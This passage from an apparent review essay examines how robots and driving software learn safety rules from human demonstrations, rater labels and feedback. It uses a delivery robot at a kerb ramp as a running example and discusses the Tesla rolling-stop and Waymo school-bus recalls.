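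Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, worked out which rules the vote removes. They first had a language model note which concepts from a fixed list, such as a false factual claim or a change of subject, occur in each conversation. A program then looked for rules, which are combinations of concepts that predict when a rater says "unsafe". The program treats a conversation as safe unless a rule applies, the same permissive default as in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. The method closely resembles inverse constraint learning but uses labels instead of demonstrations.

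As a check, Oesterling and colleagues had a language model label texts, telling it once to treat weapons as safe and once to treat drugs as safe. The rules learned from these labels reflected the difference in instructions. They then learned rules from the majority label within each demographic group and compared them with rules learned from the overall majority. Most groups had extra rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. These extra rules explained less of the disagreement for the largest group in each category, such as white raters, whose views were closer to the majority's.

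Rules in this system can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' extra rules to the majority's. They did not test how many harmless conversations this would flag. When Kim and colleagues kept every prohibition learned from any single task, the prohibitions blocked about half the open squares in their maze. Oesterling and colleagues also found that some raters had misread the task and judged what the user wrote rather than the chatbot's reply. Their description of the data includes all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. Some of the extra rules may therefore come from mistakes. Each group's rules also come from a majority vote within the group, which can leave out the views of a minority.

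Keeping the individual votes may not be enough either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. It found that 42.6% of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The researchers trained some models on the majority label, some on the proportions of votes, and some with a separate output for each rater. None of these approaches recovered the accuracy lost at that boundary. The outvoted raters in this study are those who drew the line elsewhere, and they need not belong to any particular social group.

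The choice of raters also matters before anyone counts their votes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a text was toxic.

### How much group membership explains

Several findings suggest that group differences explain only a small part of the variation in judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 raters to score how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The content of the requests explained 27.3% of the variation in the scores, while the raters' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% counting combinations of traits. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict the scores on their own. Raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher scores.

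*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports similarly weak effects for posts about US elections. The association between a rater's politics and labelling a post as a conspiracy theory was 0.07, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites work in which raters' individual habits or moral values predicted their safety labels better than their demographic group did. It still describes groups as a useful substitute because values are expensive to collect.

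Differences between groups also vary in direction, so minority raters aren't simply stricter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study in which Black participants rated a model's responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Even in DIVE, differences within groups are large. Overall agreement among its raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Latinx raters agreed with one another no more than they agreed with other raters. For Black raters, agreement within the group was 12% higher than agreement with other raters, and for the youngest Black raters it was 39% higher. People also agree on a great deal. In the collection from which Rastogi and colleagues chose their images, five trained raters were unanimous about 78% of roughly 5,200 images, though their shared training probably helped them agree.

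This evidence counts against treating any group as having a single view, and against assuming that a pool dominated by one group will usually reach the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence against the worry about rare protections. Suppose two groups give the same scores to 98 street scenes and opposite scores to two scenes with an occupied ramp. Group membership would explain all of the variation in the ramp scenes but very little of the variation overall. DIVE contains a mild version of this pattern, since ethnic groups differed most on images that might show bias. For ramp scenes, it is also more important to compare people who need the ramp with people who don't than to compare ethnic or age groups.

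If most couriers agree that blocking the ramp in front of a waiting wheelchair user is wrong, their labels would give the robot the right rule even if no wheelchair user took part, though their recordings might not.

### From judgments to behaviour

A courier who leaves the ramp clear loses 1.4 minutes, so his behaviour depends on how late he is, whether he fears a fine and whether he noticed anybody waiting, as well as on his opinion of the rule. A rater loses nothing by calling it wrong to block the ramp, so the label isolates the rater's opinion of the rule, but it doesn't show how much the rater would give up to act on it.

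A model that learns from labels also loses protections in different ways from one that learns from demonstrations. Suppose an engineer asks five couriers whether blocking an occupied ramp is wrong, and keeps a rule against it if at least three say yes. Another engineer applies Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which discards a rule after a single breach, to 20 recorded encounters. The table assumes that couriers break the rule exactly as often as they reject it when asked, and that their answers and breaches are independent.

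| Share of couriers' answers, or of encounters, that go against the rule | Chance that the panel keeps the rule | Chance that the recordings contain no breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 10% | 99% | 12% |
| 40% | 68% | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 60% | 32% | less than one in a million |

A majority vote is much safer for the wheelchair user than a hard constraint learned from recordings, as long as most couriers agree with her. If 10% disagree, the panel almost certainly keeps the rule, but a method that learns a hard constraint from recordings probably misses it. The complaint that voting silences minorities therefore doesn't carry over directly to demonstrations. A method that learns a penalty instead of a ban falls between the two.

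Assuming that couriers act as they answer probably underestimates how often they break rules. If people break rules they endorse more often than they keep rules they reject, the true gap between the two columns is even wider.

A second difference is that only couriers can produce recordings of couriers, while anybody, including the wheelchair user, can give a label. This is an advantage of labels, but inviting the public would achieve little by itself. If 2% of the population use wheelchairs, a random panel of five includes at least one wheelchair user only about 10% of the time, and she would usually have one vote out of five. She would need others to agree with her, or a method that gives her vote more weight, such as jury learning, which lets an engineer choose whose judgments count.

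Labels also avoid the problem of rare encounters, because the engineer can describe an occupied ramp as often as she likes. But she first has to think of the ramp and of recording who is waiting there.

Some rules, such as the right gap for merging, are hard to learn from labels. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they reach decisions. For such rules, recordings contain information that a questionnaire would miss. Showing raters videos of merging cars would help, but the raters wouldn't feel the pressure of traffic behind them.

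Two lessons from the studies of raters also apply to learning from demonstrations. Delphi's overall failure rate was low, but its rate for poor people was much higher, so engineers should measure a robot's breaches separately for each affected group. The gains from retraining Delphi also suggest that well-chosen examples can help even when they come from the same kind of people. With demonstrations, this only works if couriers give way when somebody is waiting.

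None of these studies recorded how the raters behave outside the experiment, so they don't show how much people's judgments differ from their actions. A company could measure this for its own couriers by asking each of them about the occupied ramp and comparing the answers with the recordings.

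## Evidence from recorded traffic and robots on public streets

Studies with simulated couriers and paid raters can only suggest what would happen on a real street. Researchers have also run inverse constraint learning on recordings of real traffic, and regulators have investigated commercial self-driving cars that broke rules meant to protect people outside the cars.

### What the motorway recordings contain

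The most realistic benchmark for these methods uses HighD, a set of vehicle movements that researchers filmed by drone above German motorways. Liu and colleagues used HighD only for the surrounding traffic, and their demonstrations came from artificial drivers. They split the recordings into 3,041 scenes. In each scene, a program takes over one car and has to reach the far end of the road without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The program receives 76 numbers, including its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles.

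Liu and colleagues chose their limits of 40 m/s and 20 m by trial and error rather than from the drivers or the law. They first tried lower speed limits, closer to those in most countries. But these motorways had no speed limit, and in many scenes the car started at more than 35 m/s (126 km/h), so it broke a 35 m/s limit before the program had done anything.

Drivers are usually advised to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which means 60 m at the average speed of about 30 m/s. When Liu and colleagues required a gap of 60 m, or even 40 m, programs given the rule kept driving off the road to maintain the distance. The researchers settled on 20 m, which is two-thirds of a second at that speed.

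They also chose limits that a program would often break if it was not given them, because otherwise the benchmark could not show whether an algorithm had learned anything. This is sensible, but it excludes rules that seldom apply, like the one at the kerb ramp.

Even these two rules, which apply at every moment of the drive, were hard to recover. Cars trained with Liu and colleagues' method broke the speed limit in 24% of test runs and the distance limit in 31%. A rival method did better, at 14% and 19%, but its cars left the road much more often. These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results varied a good deal.

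Gaurav and colleagues did learn from the human drivers, using about 100 recorded trips to infer a constraint on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The inferred gap was 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m at 40 m/s, or three to four seconds in both cases. At the higher speed, this is more than six times the gap in the benchmark. Perhaps the recorded drivers were cautious, or perhaps the method forbade distances they had no reason to choose, as happened with the open squares in the maze. It is unclear which explanation is right because nobody knows what rule the drivers were following. The learned rule also uses only speed and distance, so it can't distinguish a truck from a car or a wet road from a dry one.

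HighD consists of drone recordings of German motorways, where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed, so it contains no encounters with wheelchair users on the pavement. The recordings show vehicles from above, which gives their positions and speeds but little information about the people inside. HighD is a reasonable source for following distances, which protect everybody on the road about equally, but it can't provide evidence about minority protections.

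Recordings of city streets could include many pedestrians but too few useful encounters with wheelchair users. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians, one in 500 uses a wheelchair, and one in ten of those is waiting for a driver to give way. That leaves two useful encounters, and they are usable only if the image labels mark the wheelchair as well as the person.

### Three reasons why a machine may ignore a protection

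The cars that regulators have investigated use commercial software, not the published algorithms for inferring constraints. Evidence from these cars can show, at most, whether the same problem arises when companies use other methods to learn from human drivers. A car may also break a rule for reasons unrelated to learning from people, and each reason leaves different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
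|---|---|---|
| The machine learned the behaviour from people | Recorded people do the same in the same situation, and the behaviour changes when the training recordings change | Other recordings, or a rule from another source |
| A designer programmed the behaviour | The software contains a setting or an order of priorities that produces it | Changing that setting or order |
| The machine failed to perceive something | Its logs omit or misidentify the person, sign or signal | Better detection |

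These reasons can also combine, as they did in some of the cases below.

### Rolling through stop signs

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. A "rolling stop" function allowed them to pass at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through junctions with stop signs on every approach. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the function worked only when seven conditions were met. These included that the function was enabled in the car's settings, visibility was sufficient, and the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car came to a complete stop.

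Tesla's designers chose this function and specified its conditions, and the company could remove it with a software update. It matches a common human habit, which the designers may have had in mind, but if so, the habit entered the software through a programmer and not through training on recordings.

Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function, but it protected pedestrians only if the car detected them. A full stop at every sign gives a driver time to notice people they missed at first. A car that stops only for people it has already detected loses that time, which matters most for those who are easily hidden, such as a child or a wheelchair user behind a parked van.

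In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely at stop signs. A year earlier, Tesla had said it would disable the rolling-stop function, so these failures may have had another cause, but the examples don't show whether it was learning, programming or perception.

The best evidence for learning from people comes from version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which relied on a neural network trained on video clips. During a demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. According to InsideEVs, a car news site, Tesla engineer Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Elon Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators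 insisted.

If the figure is right, 199 out of 200 drivers do not stop as the law requires, so a program could not learn the rule from ordinary driving, even though drivers meet stop signs all the time. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard the rule after the first recording or two. A company that kept only recordings of lawful stops would have to throw away 995 out of every 1,000. If asked, most of the same drivers would probably say that one should stop at a stop sign.

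The figure comes from the company and depends on what counts as stopping. It also combines empty junctions with those where someone is waiting to cross. Drivers who roll through an empty junction may stop for a pedestrian, just as couriers who use a ramp when nobody needs it may leave it clear when someone does. A wheelchair user would need to know how many drivers stop when she is waiting to cross.

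Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on how its system differs from a rule-based regulation for driver assistance, says that its network comes to understand traffic rules, among other things, by imitating safe, high-quality human driving. Which driving counts as high-quality is another choice that designers make, though. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that federal officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that don't strictly follow the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

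Imitation is a less likely explanation for Teslas running red lights. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that entered junctions against a red light while the system was engaged. Four of the resulting crashes caused injuries. In some incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop, and several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. People do run red lights, but they seldom stop at one and then drive on before it changes. The repetition at one junction suggests that something there, perhaps the position of the lights, caused the errors. This is only a guess, since the investigation had just begun and Tesla had already acted to address the problem at that junction.

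### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This rule resembles the one about the kerb ramp because it protects children, who don't drive and so are never among the demonstrators, and because drivers can save time by ignoring it.

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

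Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, the car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

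On this account, the fault was in how the designers had ranked the car's priorities, and a change in the predictions exposed it. The car had recognised the bus and was already yielding to it, so perception was not the main problem. Waiting for the bus is a legal constraint, but the software treated it as an aim that another aim could outweigh. Waymo's correction, installed between 5 and 17 November, stopped the aim of keeping out of the way from overriding the duty to wait.

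It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo trained its prediction method on recorded traffic. If it did, human behaviour could have played a part, but the recordings would have supplied a forecast of what the bus would do, not a rule that cars may pass it. The explanation also comes from Waymo, which had an interest in describing a single fault that it had already fixed.

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, had received at least two dozen violations by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. At least four of them came after the corrective update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

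A later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant misperceived the scene, and the system's design let that answer override the car's correct decision to stop.

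Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the update, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an account of the agency's filing on the website Bot Mutiny. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

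The inquiry does not establish that the correction failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the update includes most of a school year. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the update even if the cars broke the rule less often per bus. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing how many buses the cars met.

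### Comparing the machines with human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers around the Austin school district's buses, a number the district says it has since reduced. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so this figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's two dozen. A fair comparison would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups.

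Peña also said that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This may well be true, and it matters a great deal to pedestrians as a whole. But a system with a low overall failure rate can still repeatedly fail one group, as Delphi's results for poor people showed.

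The human violations weaken the case for learning this rule from drivers. A method that infers hard constraints would reject the rule because drivers sometimes break it, and a large enough time saving could outweigh a learned penalty. A car that follows the written law can avoid both problems, though its designers could still make a different mistake.

Recordings may still help where the law doesn't specify what to do. In Santa Monica, California, a pupil got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran into the road between two cars. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A careful driver might or might not have slowed down further on seeing a line of cars near a school. A speed limit sets only the maximum, but recordings of drivers in such places could show how much they slow down.

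### Whether written law fills the gap

A company could reply that it never relies on behaviour alone, because the traffic code already requires cars to stop at stop signs and for school buses, and regulators make companies correct machines that break these rules. The cases above largely support this. Tesla disabled its rolling-stop function after two meetings with NHTSA, and later trained its network to stop because regulators insisted, although its own data suggested that almost nobody stops. Waymo changed the order of priorities in its software.

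The law did not prevent the breaches, however. The legal status of stop signs and school buses was the same before and after the companies released their software. Tesla introduced the rolling stop in October 2020 and decided to withdraw it 15 months later. Waymo finished its update eight weeks after the first known incident. In the meantime, the designers' choices determined how the cars treated these protections, and the people they were meant to protect had no say.

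Corrections also depended on somebody noticing the problem and being able to complain. A television station broadcast the video from Atlanta. In Austin, a school district reported the violations, wrote to NHTSA and asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Children have parents and a school district to act for them, and the police can issue a citation for a specific offence. By contrast, probably nobody collects reports from wheelchair users who lose two minutes at a blocked ramp, and a rule written for parked cars may not cover a delivery robot that stops briefly.

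Written law therefore works well for protections that lawmakers have recognised and somebody enforces, but less well for courtesies that no law requires.

### Finding the cause at the kerb ramp

If the delivery company's robot stops on a ramp in front of a waiting wheelchair user, it may have learned this from couriers who do the same. A designer may instead have programmed it to wait at ramps to keep the rest of the pavement free. It would then block one person to avoid obstructing others, much as Waymo's cars passed school buses to avoid holding them up. Or its cameras may have missed the wheelchair user or mistaken the wheelchair for a bicycle.

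The company can test these explanations one at a time by replaying the encounter in a simulator. It can first mark the wheelchair user correctly. If the robot now gives way, the error was in perception. If not, the engineers can disable any instruction that sends the robot to ramps and replay the encounter. If the robot still blocks the ramp, they should check whether the training recordings include such encounters and, if so, what the couriers did when somebody was waiting.

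Outsiders can't run these tests, which require the robot's logs, software and training data. Tesla and Waymo explained their faults publicly because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects in vehicles. A passer-by's video could prove that the robot blocked the ramp, but it couldn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

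## Methods that add objections and labels from affected people

A wheelchair user who finds a robot on her ramp can object to it even though she cannot read its logs. Researchers have developed several ways to learn from people's opinions of behaviour as well as from recordings. People can stop a program, rank its runs, name cases that it must treat alike, or vote on examples. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that only people who can operate the system can give demonstrations, and that learning from interventions removes this restriction.

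### Stopping the robot

In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023), a supervisor watches a program and stops it when it behaves dangerously. The program infers which states are probably dangerous by applying Bayes' rule to a simple probabilistic model of when people give stop signals. It inferred the constraints effectively in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI.

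The inference depends on an accurate model of the supervisor, so Poletti (2022), in *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning*, collected stop signals from 100 volunteers. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, report that these signals fitted the model "reasonably well". Volunteers in a study may behave differently from someone stranded on the pavement.

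As an invented example, suppose that people stop the robot in 30% of the cases where it does something forbidden, and by mistake in 1% of the cases where it does something harmless. The program starts with a 5% probability that blocking an occupied ramp is forbidden. One stop raises this to 61%, and a second raises it to 98%. Each time the robot blocks an occupied ramp and nobody stops it, the probability falls slightly, and about ten such cases cancel one stop. This method preserves a rare protection much better than Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, in which a single breach outweighs any number of couriers who gave way.

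The result changes if people object less often than the model assumes. Suppose wheelchair users stop the robot in only one of 20 encounters, because the button is out of reach or they have given up complaining. The 19 encounters without a stop then outweigh the one with a stop, and the program raises its estimate of the probability that it may block the ramp.

A shout or a fine could also serve as a stop signal, if the recordings include it. A courier's breach would then be evidence for the rule, since people seldom protest about things they think are allowed. But this gives more weight to people who protest more. A shopkeeper who dislikes vans outside his window may shout at every courier, while a wheelchair user who turns round and takes another street adds no objection to the recordings.

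*Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) also presents a method that learns from people who intervene. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes that method as using only sparse interventions from an expert. An expert supervising a robot may be no more likely than a courier to notice who is waiting at the ramp, so the method would protect the wheelchair user only if she, or somebody who looks out for her, can intervene.

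### How much a stop reveals

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback because they are infrequent and provide little information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) supports this with a proof. A stop compares a run that ends at that moment with the same run continued, while people giving comparisons can judge any two runs, including runs that start from different places. Some reward functions are therefore consistent with every possible stop but rank two separate runs in the wrong order, and comparisons rule these out.

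If a wheelchair user stops the robot on the ramp, the program learns that continuing was worse than stopping, but not whether the robot should have used the loading bay or the space 1.4 minutes away. But the proof compares all possible stops with all possible comparisons, and the company will have only a few of either. Somebody who needs the ramp now is also more likely to press a button than to answer questions about pairs of recordings.

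When feedback covers a whole run, the program has to work out which part was bad. If a wheelchair user marks a 20-minute delivery as unsafe, the cause could be the ramp, the robot's speed on the pavement or the way it crossed the road. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) address this problem, which they call credit assignment, for cases where nobody has defined safety in advance and feedback is sparse. Comparing runs helps here too. If the wheelchair user marks only the runs in which the robot stopped on an occupied ramp, and these have nothing else in common, the program can find the cause.

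The company can also ask people instead of waiting for complaints. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues study a program that is given the reward but has to learn the constraints by asking, such as what counts as safe and comfortable driving. Because human judgments are expensive, they look for a method that needs as few as possible, and they prove that no method could do substantially better than theirs in the worst case. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies a similar idea to demonstrations by a robot arm. Its algorithm wrongly marked fewer safe areas as forbidden, and fewer forbidden areas as safe, than one that chose new demonstrations at random.

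### Ranking good and bad runs

Papadimitriou and Brown ask people to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Every demonstration in a better group is treated as preferable to every one in a worse group, so three groups of 60 demonstrations each provide 10,800 comparisons. For each feature of a situation, the program infers whether it is a constraint and how large the penalty for breaking it is. It changes these values at random and mostly keeps the changes that make the rankings more probable. Unlike most neural-network methods, it doesn't have to train a new program in every round.

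The usual formula for preferences uses only which run is better. Papadimitriou and Brown object that hitting a pedestrian and hitting a tree branch are both bad but hardly comparable. They therefore add a margin, an amount by which the better run's reward must exceed the worse one's. The user might say that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The program tries several margins and keeps those that reproduce this ratio.

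They first tested the method on a simulated point that moves towards a goal past two forbidden areas, with true penalties of 10 and 100. The program identified both constraints, and its estimates improved considerably with the margins. They then compared the method with that of Gaurav and colleagues on two simulated robots that must not go beyond a certain position.

| Simulated robot | True limit | Squared error, Gaurav and colleagues | Squared error, ranked groups |
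|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8 | 69.7 | 0.07 |
| Ant | 10 | 103.4 | 0.20 |

An error of 69.7 means the older method was off by about eight units. It tended to place the limit near the robots' starting point, which ruled out almost all forward movement. The new method was also six to seven times faster.

This is a large improvement, but the two methods received different information. The older one received 200 demonstrations described as good, although some broke the limit. The new one received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, with each one labeled good or bad. The experiment therefore shows the value of having somebody identify the bad runs. The demonstrations came from simulated robots and the researchers supplied the rankings, so the experiment had no human participants.

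In the original calculation, the gain from the ramp rule did not depend on how much a breach harms the wheelchair user. Margins could fix this. If she ranks the deliveries, she can put blocked ramps in a worse group than late parcels and say how much worse they are, but the result is still a penalty rather than a ban.

### Fairness rules from 43 students

People can also state a constraint directly. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, assume that people often cannot define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. They show somebody two individuals and ask whether a program should treat them alike, treat one at least as well as the other, or face no such restriction. The answers become constraints on the program, which otherwise predicts as accurately as possible.

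They tested this on the data behind COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, described by age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, and said whether the program should treat the two equally. Together they said that 1,432 pairs should be treated equally, about 33 per student.

For each student, the algorithm searched for the most accurate predictions that gave every named pair similar probabilities of reoffending. Without constraints, the predictions were wrong 32% of the time, and the strictest constraints raised this to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Some students' constraints greatly reduced the unfairness they had identified with little loss of accuracy, while for others, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the reduction in unfairness. Naming more pairs generally led to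 more errors, but even among students who named about 16 pairs, the error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points.

Jung and colleagues also treated all the students as one panel. They let the program break constraints up to a set limit, with each breach counted in proportion to the share of the panel that asked for the constraint. Breaking a constraint that one student in 43 wanted therefore counted only a forty-third as much as breaking one that everybody wanted. With a limit of about 25%, the program could make exactly the predictions it would have made without any constraints. Jung and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of the constraints account for all the difficulty.

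This is reassuring about how much performance is lost to fairness, but less so for a minority. A program with a limited allowance for breaking constraints gains nothing by breaking those that don't affect its behaviour, so it uses the allowance on those that do. If only the wheelchair user asks the robot to keep off the ramp, breaking her constraint uses little of the allowance and improves the robot's performance on its task.

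Jung and colleagues point out that the students were not affected people and suggest asking prison inmates instead. The form of the question would also matter at the ramp. A wheelchair user could require the robot to give way to her at least as readily as it gives way to a van, but a robot that gives way to neither would satisfy this constraint because it only compares the two.

### Choosing the jury

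In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that changing a jury's make-up altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a program on these ratings to predict how each rater would score an unrated comment.

The engineer then sets the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their scores, and combines the juries' results into one verdict. It can also report the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

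The jury program's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that knew only the raters' groups and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating raters as individuals, which fits the evidence that group membership explains little of the disagreement about harm. The improvement was largest for Black raters, the group for which the ordinary classifier was least accurate. The average error for them fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and the jury program's errors were similar across racial groups.

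Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The moderators gave non-White raters 2.9 times as many seats as they implicitly have in the original dataset, and non-binary raters 31.5 times as many. So people asked to choose a jury may well give minorities more representation than a dataset does by default. But the moderators still chose on behalf of the minorities, and only from the raters available. The dataset includes each rater's gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and attitude to religion, but not disability, so the moderators could not have reserved a seat for a wheelchair user.

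If a similar dataset did include wheelchair users, the verdict would depend on how many jury seats they had. A jury rules against an action only if its average score is above 1. Suppose that jurors who use wheelchairs give a blocked ramp the highest score, 4, and everybody else gives it 0. With one of the 12 seats, the average is 0.33 and the robot may block the ramp. With three, the average is exactly 1, which is still not enough, so wheelchair users would need four seats, far more than their share of the population.

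Gordon and colleagues partly solve this by letting the jury vary with the case, for example by including more women when a comment may be misogynistic. The company could similarly reserve half the seats for wheelchair users whenever a scene includes a ramp, but it would first have to realise that ramps call for a different jury. When the program lacks ratings from one person, it also draws on the ratings of similar people, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it may do this too much when a group is small. The vote it predicts for a wheelchair user could then differ from the one a real wheelchair user would cast.

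### Weighing norms that conflict

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with comparisons. The program first learns a separate reward from each demonstrator. It then shows a person two of its own runs at a time, the person picks the better one, and the program uses these choices to set the weight of each reward. It selects pairs to narrow down the weights as much as possible.

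In one of their tests, which resembles the courier's job, a simulated agent has 50 steps to deliver packages on a 16-by-16 grid. The grid also contains people who need help, dirty tiles, and vases that break if the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and the other from an agent that cleaned tiles, and both agents avoided the vases. After 25 answers about the balance between delivering, helping and cleaning, the program's behaviour closely matched the desired ratio in most cases.

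Peschl and colleagues also tested whether somebody could misuse the questions by always favouring the run with more broken vases. The program still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the answers can only shift weight between the two demonstrators' rewards, and both rewards discourage breaking vases. Hostile answers therefore cannot override a norm that all demonstrators share.

However, this test left out the reward for deliveries. When Peschl and colleagues included it, programs that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases. The company's interest in speed could similarly outweigh the wheelchair user's protection, even if every courier respected it. If no courier respected it, none of the learned rewards would contain it, so no answer could give it any weight.

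The balance depends on one person's answers, though in these tests a program supplied them. Results became markedly worse when 10% of the answers were random. Peschl and colleagues also tested a method that learns from comparisons without demonstrations. In two of three settings, it did not learn to avoid the vases, probably because the questions seldom included runs with few broken vases. An occupied ramp would be similarly rare. If the company asked about 25 random pairs of deliveries, only about one pair would include anybody waiting.

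### Writing the rule down and learning its weight

An engineer who knows about the ramp could put the rule on a list. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) write norms in a formal logic that can express "this must never happen" or "this must hold until that happens". The program learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each norm when it cannot satisfy them all. The penalty for a run is the sum of the weights of the norms it breaks at each moment, with later moments counting for less.

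Their test uses a 3-by-3 grid with a good square in the top left corner and a bad square directly below it. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, so the direct path leads through the bad square. One norm requires the agent to be in the good square at all times, and the other forbids it from ever being in the bad square. The demonstrations depend on the ratio of the two norms' weights.

| Weight of avoiding the bad square, relative to reaching the good one | What the agent does |
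|---|---|
| Below about 1.8 | Walks straight through the bad square |
| 1.8 to 9.5 | Goes round by the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the far edge |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good square |

The algorithm recovered weights in the right range in all four cases. Except in the last case, it also gave almost no weight to two irrelevant norms that the researchers had added as a distraction. The algorithm therefore works as intended, and in the first case it learned to break a rule labeled absolute in its own list.

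So the company gains little by writing "never block an occupied ramp" if the couriers' behaviour then determines the rule's weight. In the earlier calculation, couriers who blocked the ramp in 10% of encounters implied a penalty of 3.6 minutes. Listing the rule ensures that the algorithm includes it, but the weight still depends on how often the couriers break it. An engineer who wants a real prohibition has to set the weight herself or treat the rule as a hard constraint.

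Measuring harm by time also works poorly for the ramp, since blocking it for one minute may make someone miss a train. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the badness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the breach lasts. Their method's computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray) learns both the rules and their order of priority by combining imitation of experts with the program's own exploration. It produces a hierarchy of logical constraints that people can read and that allows exceptions. An organisation of wheelchair users could check this hierarchy for a rule about ramps, which it cannot do with a neural network. If the rule were missing, somebody would still have to add it.

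### Repairing the kerb-ramp example

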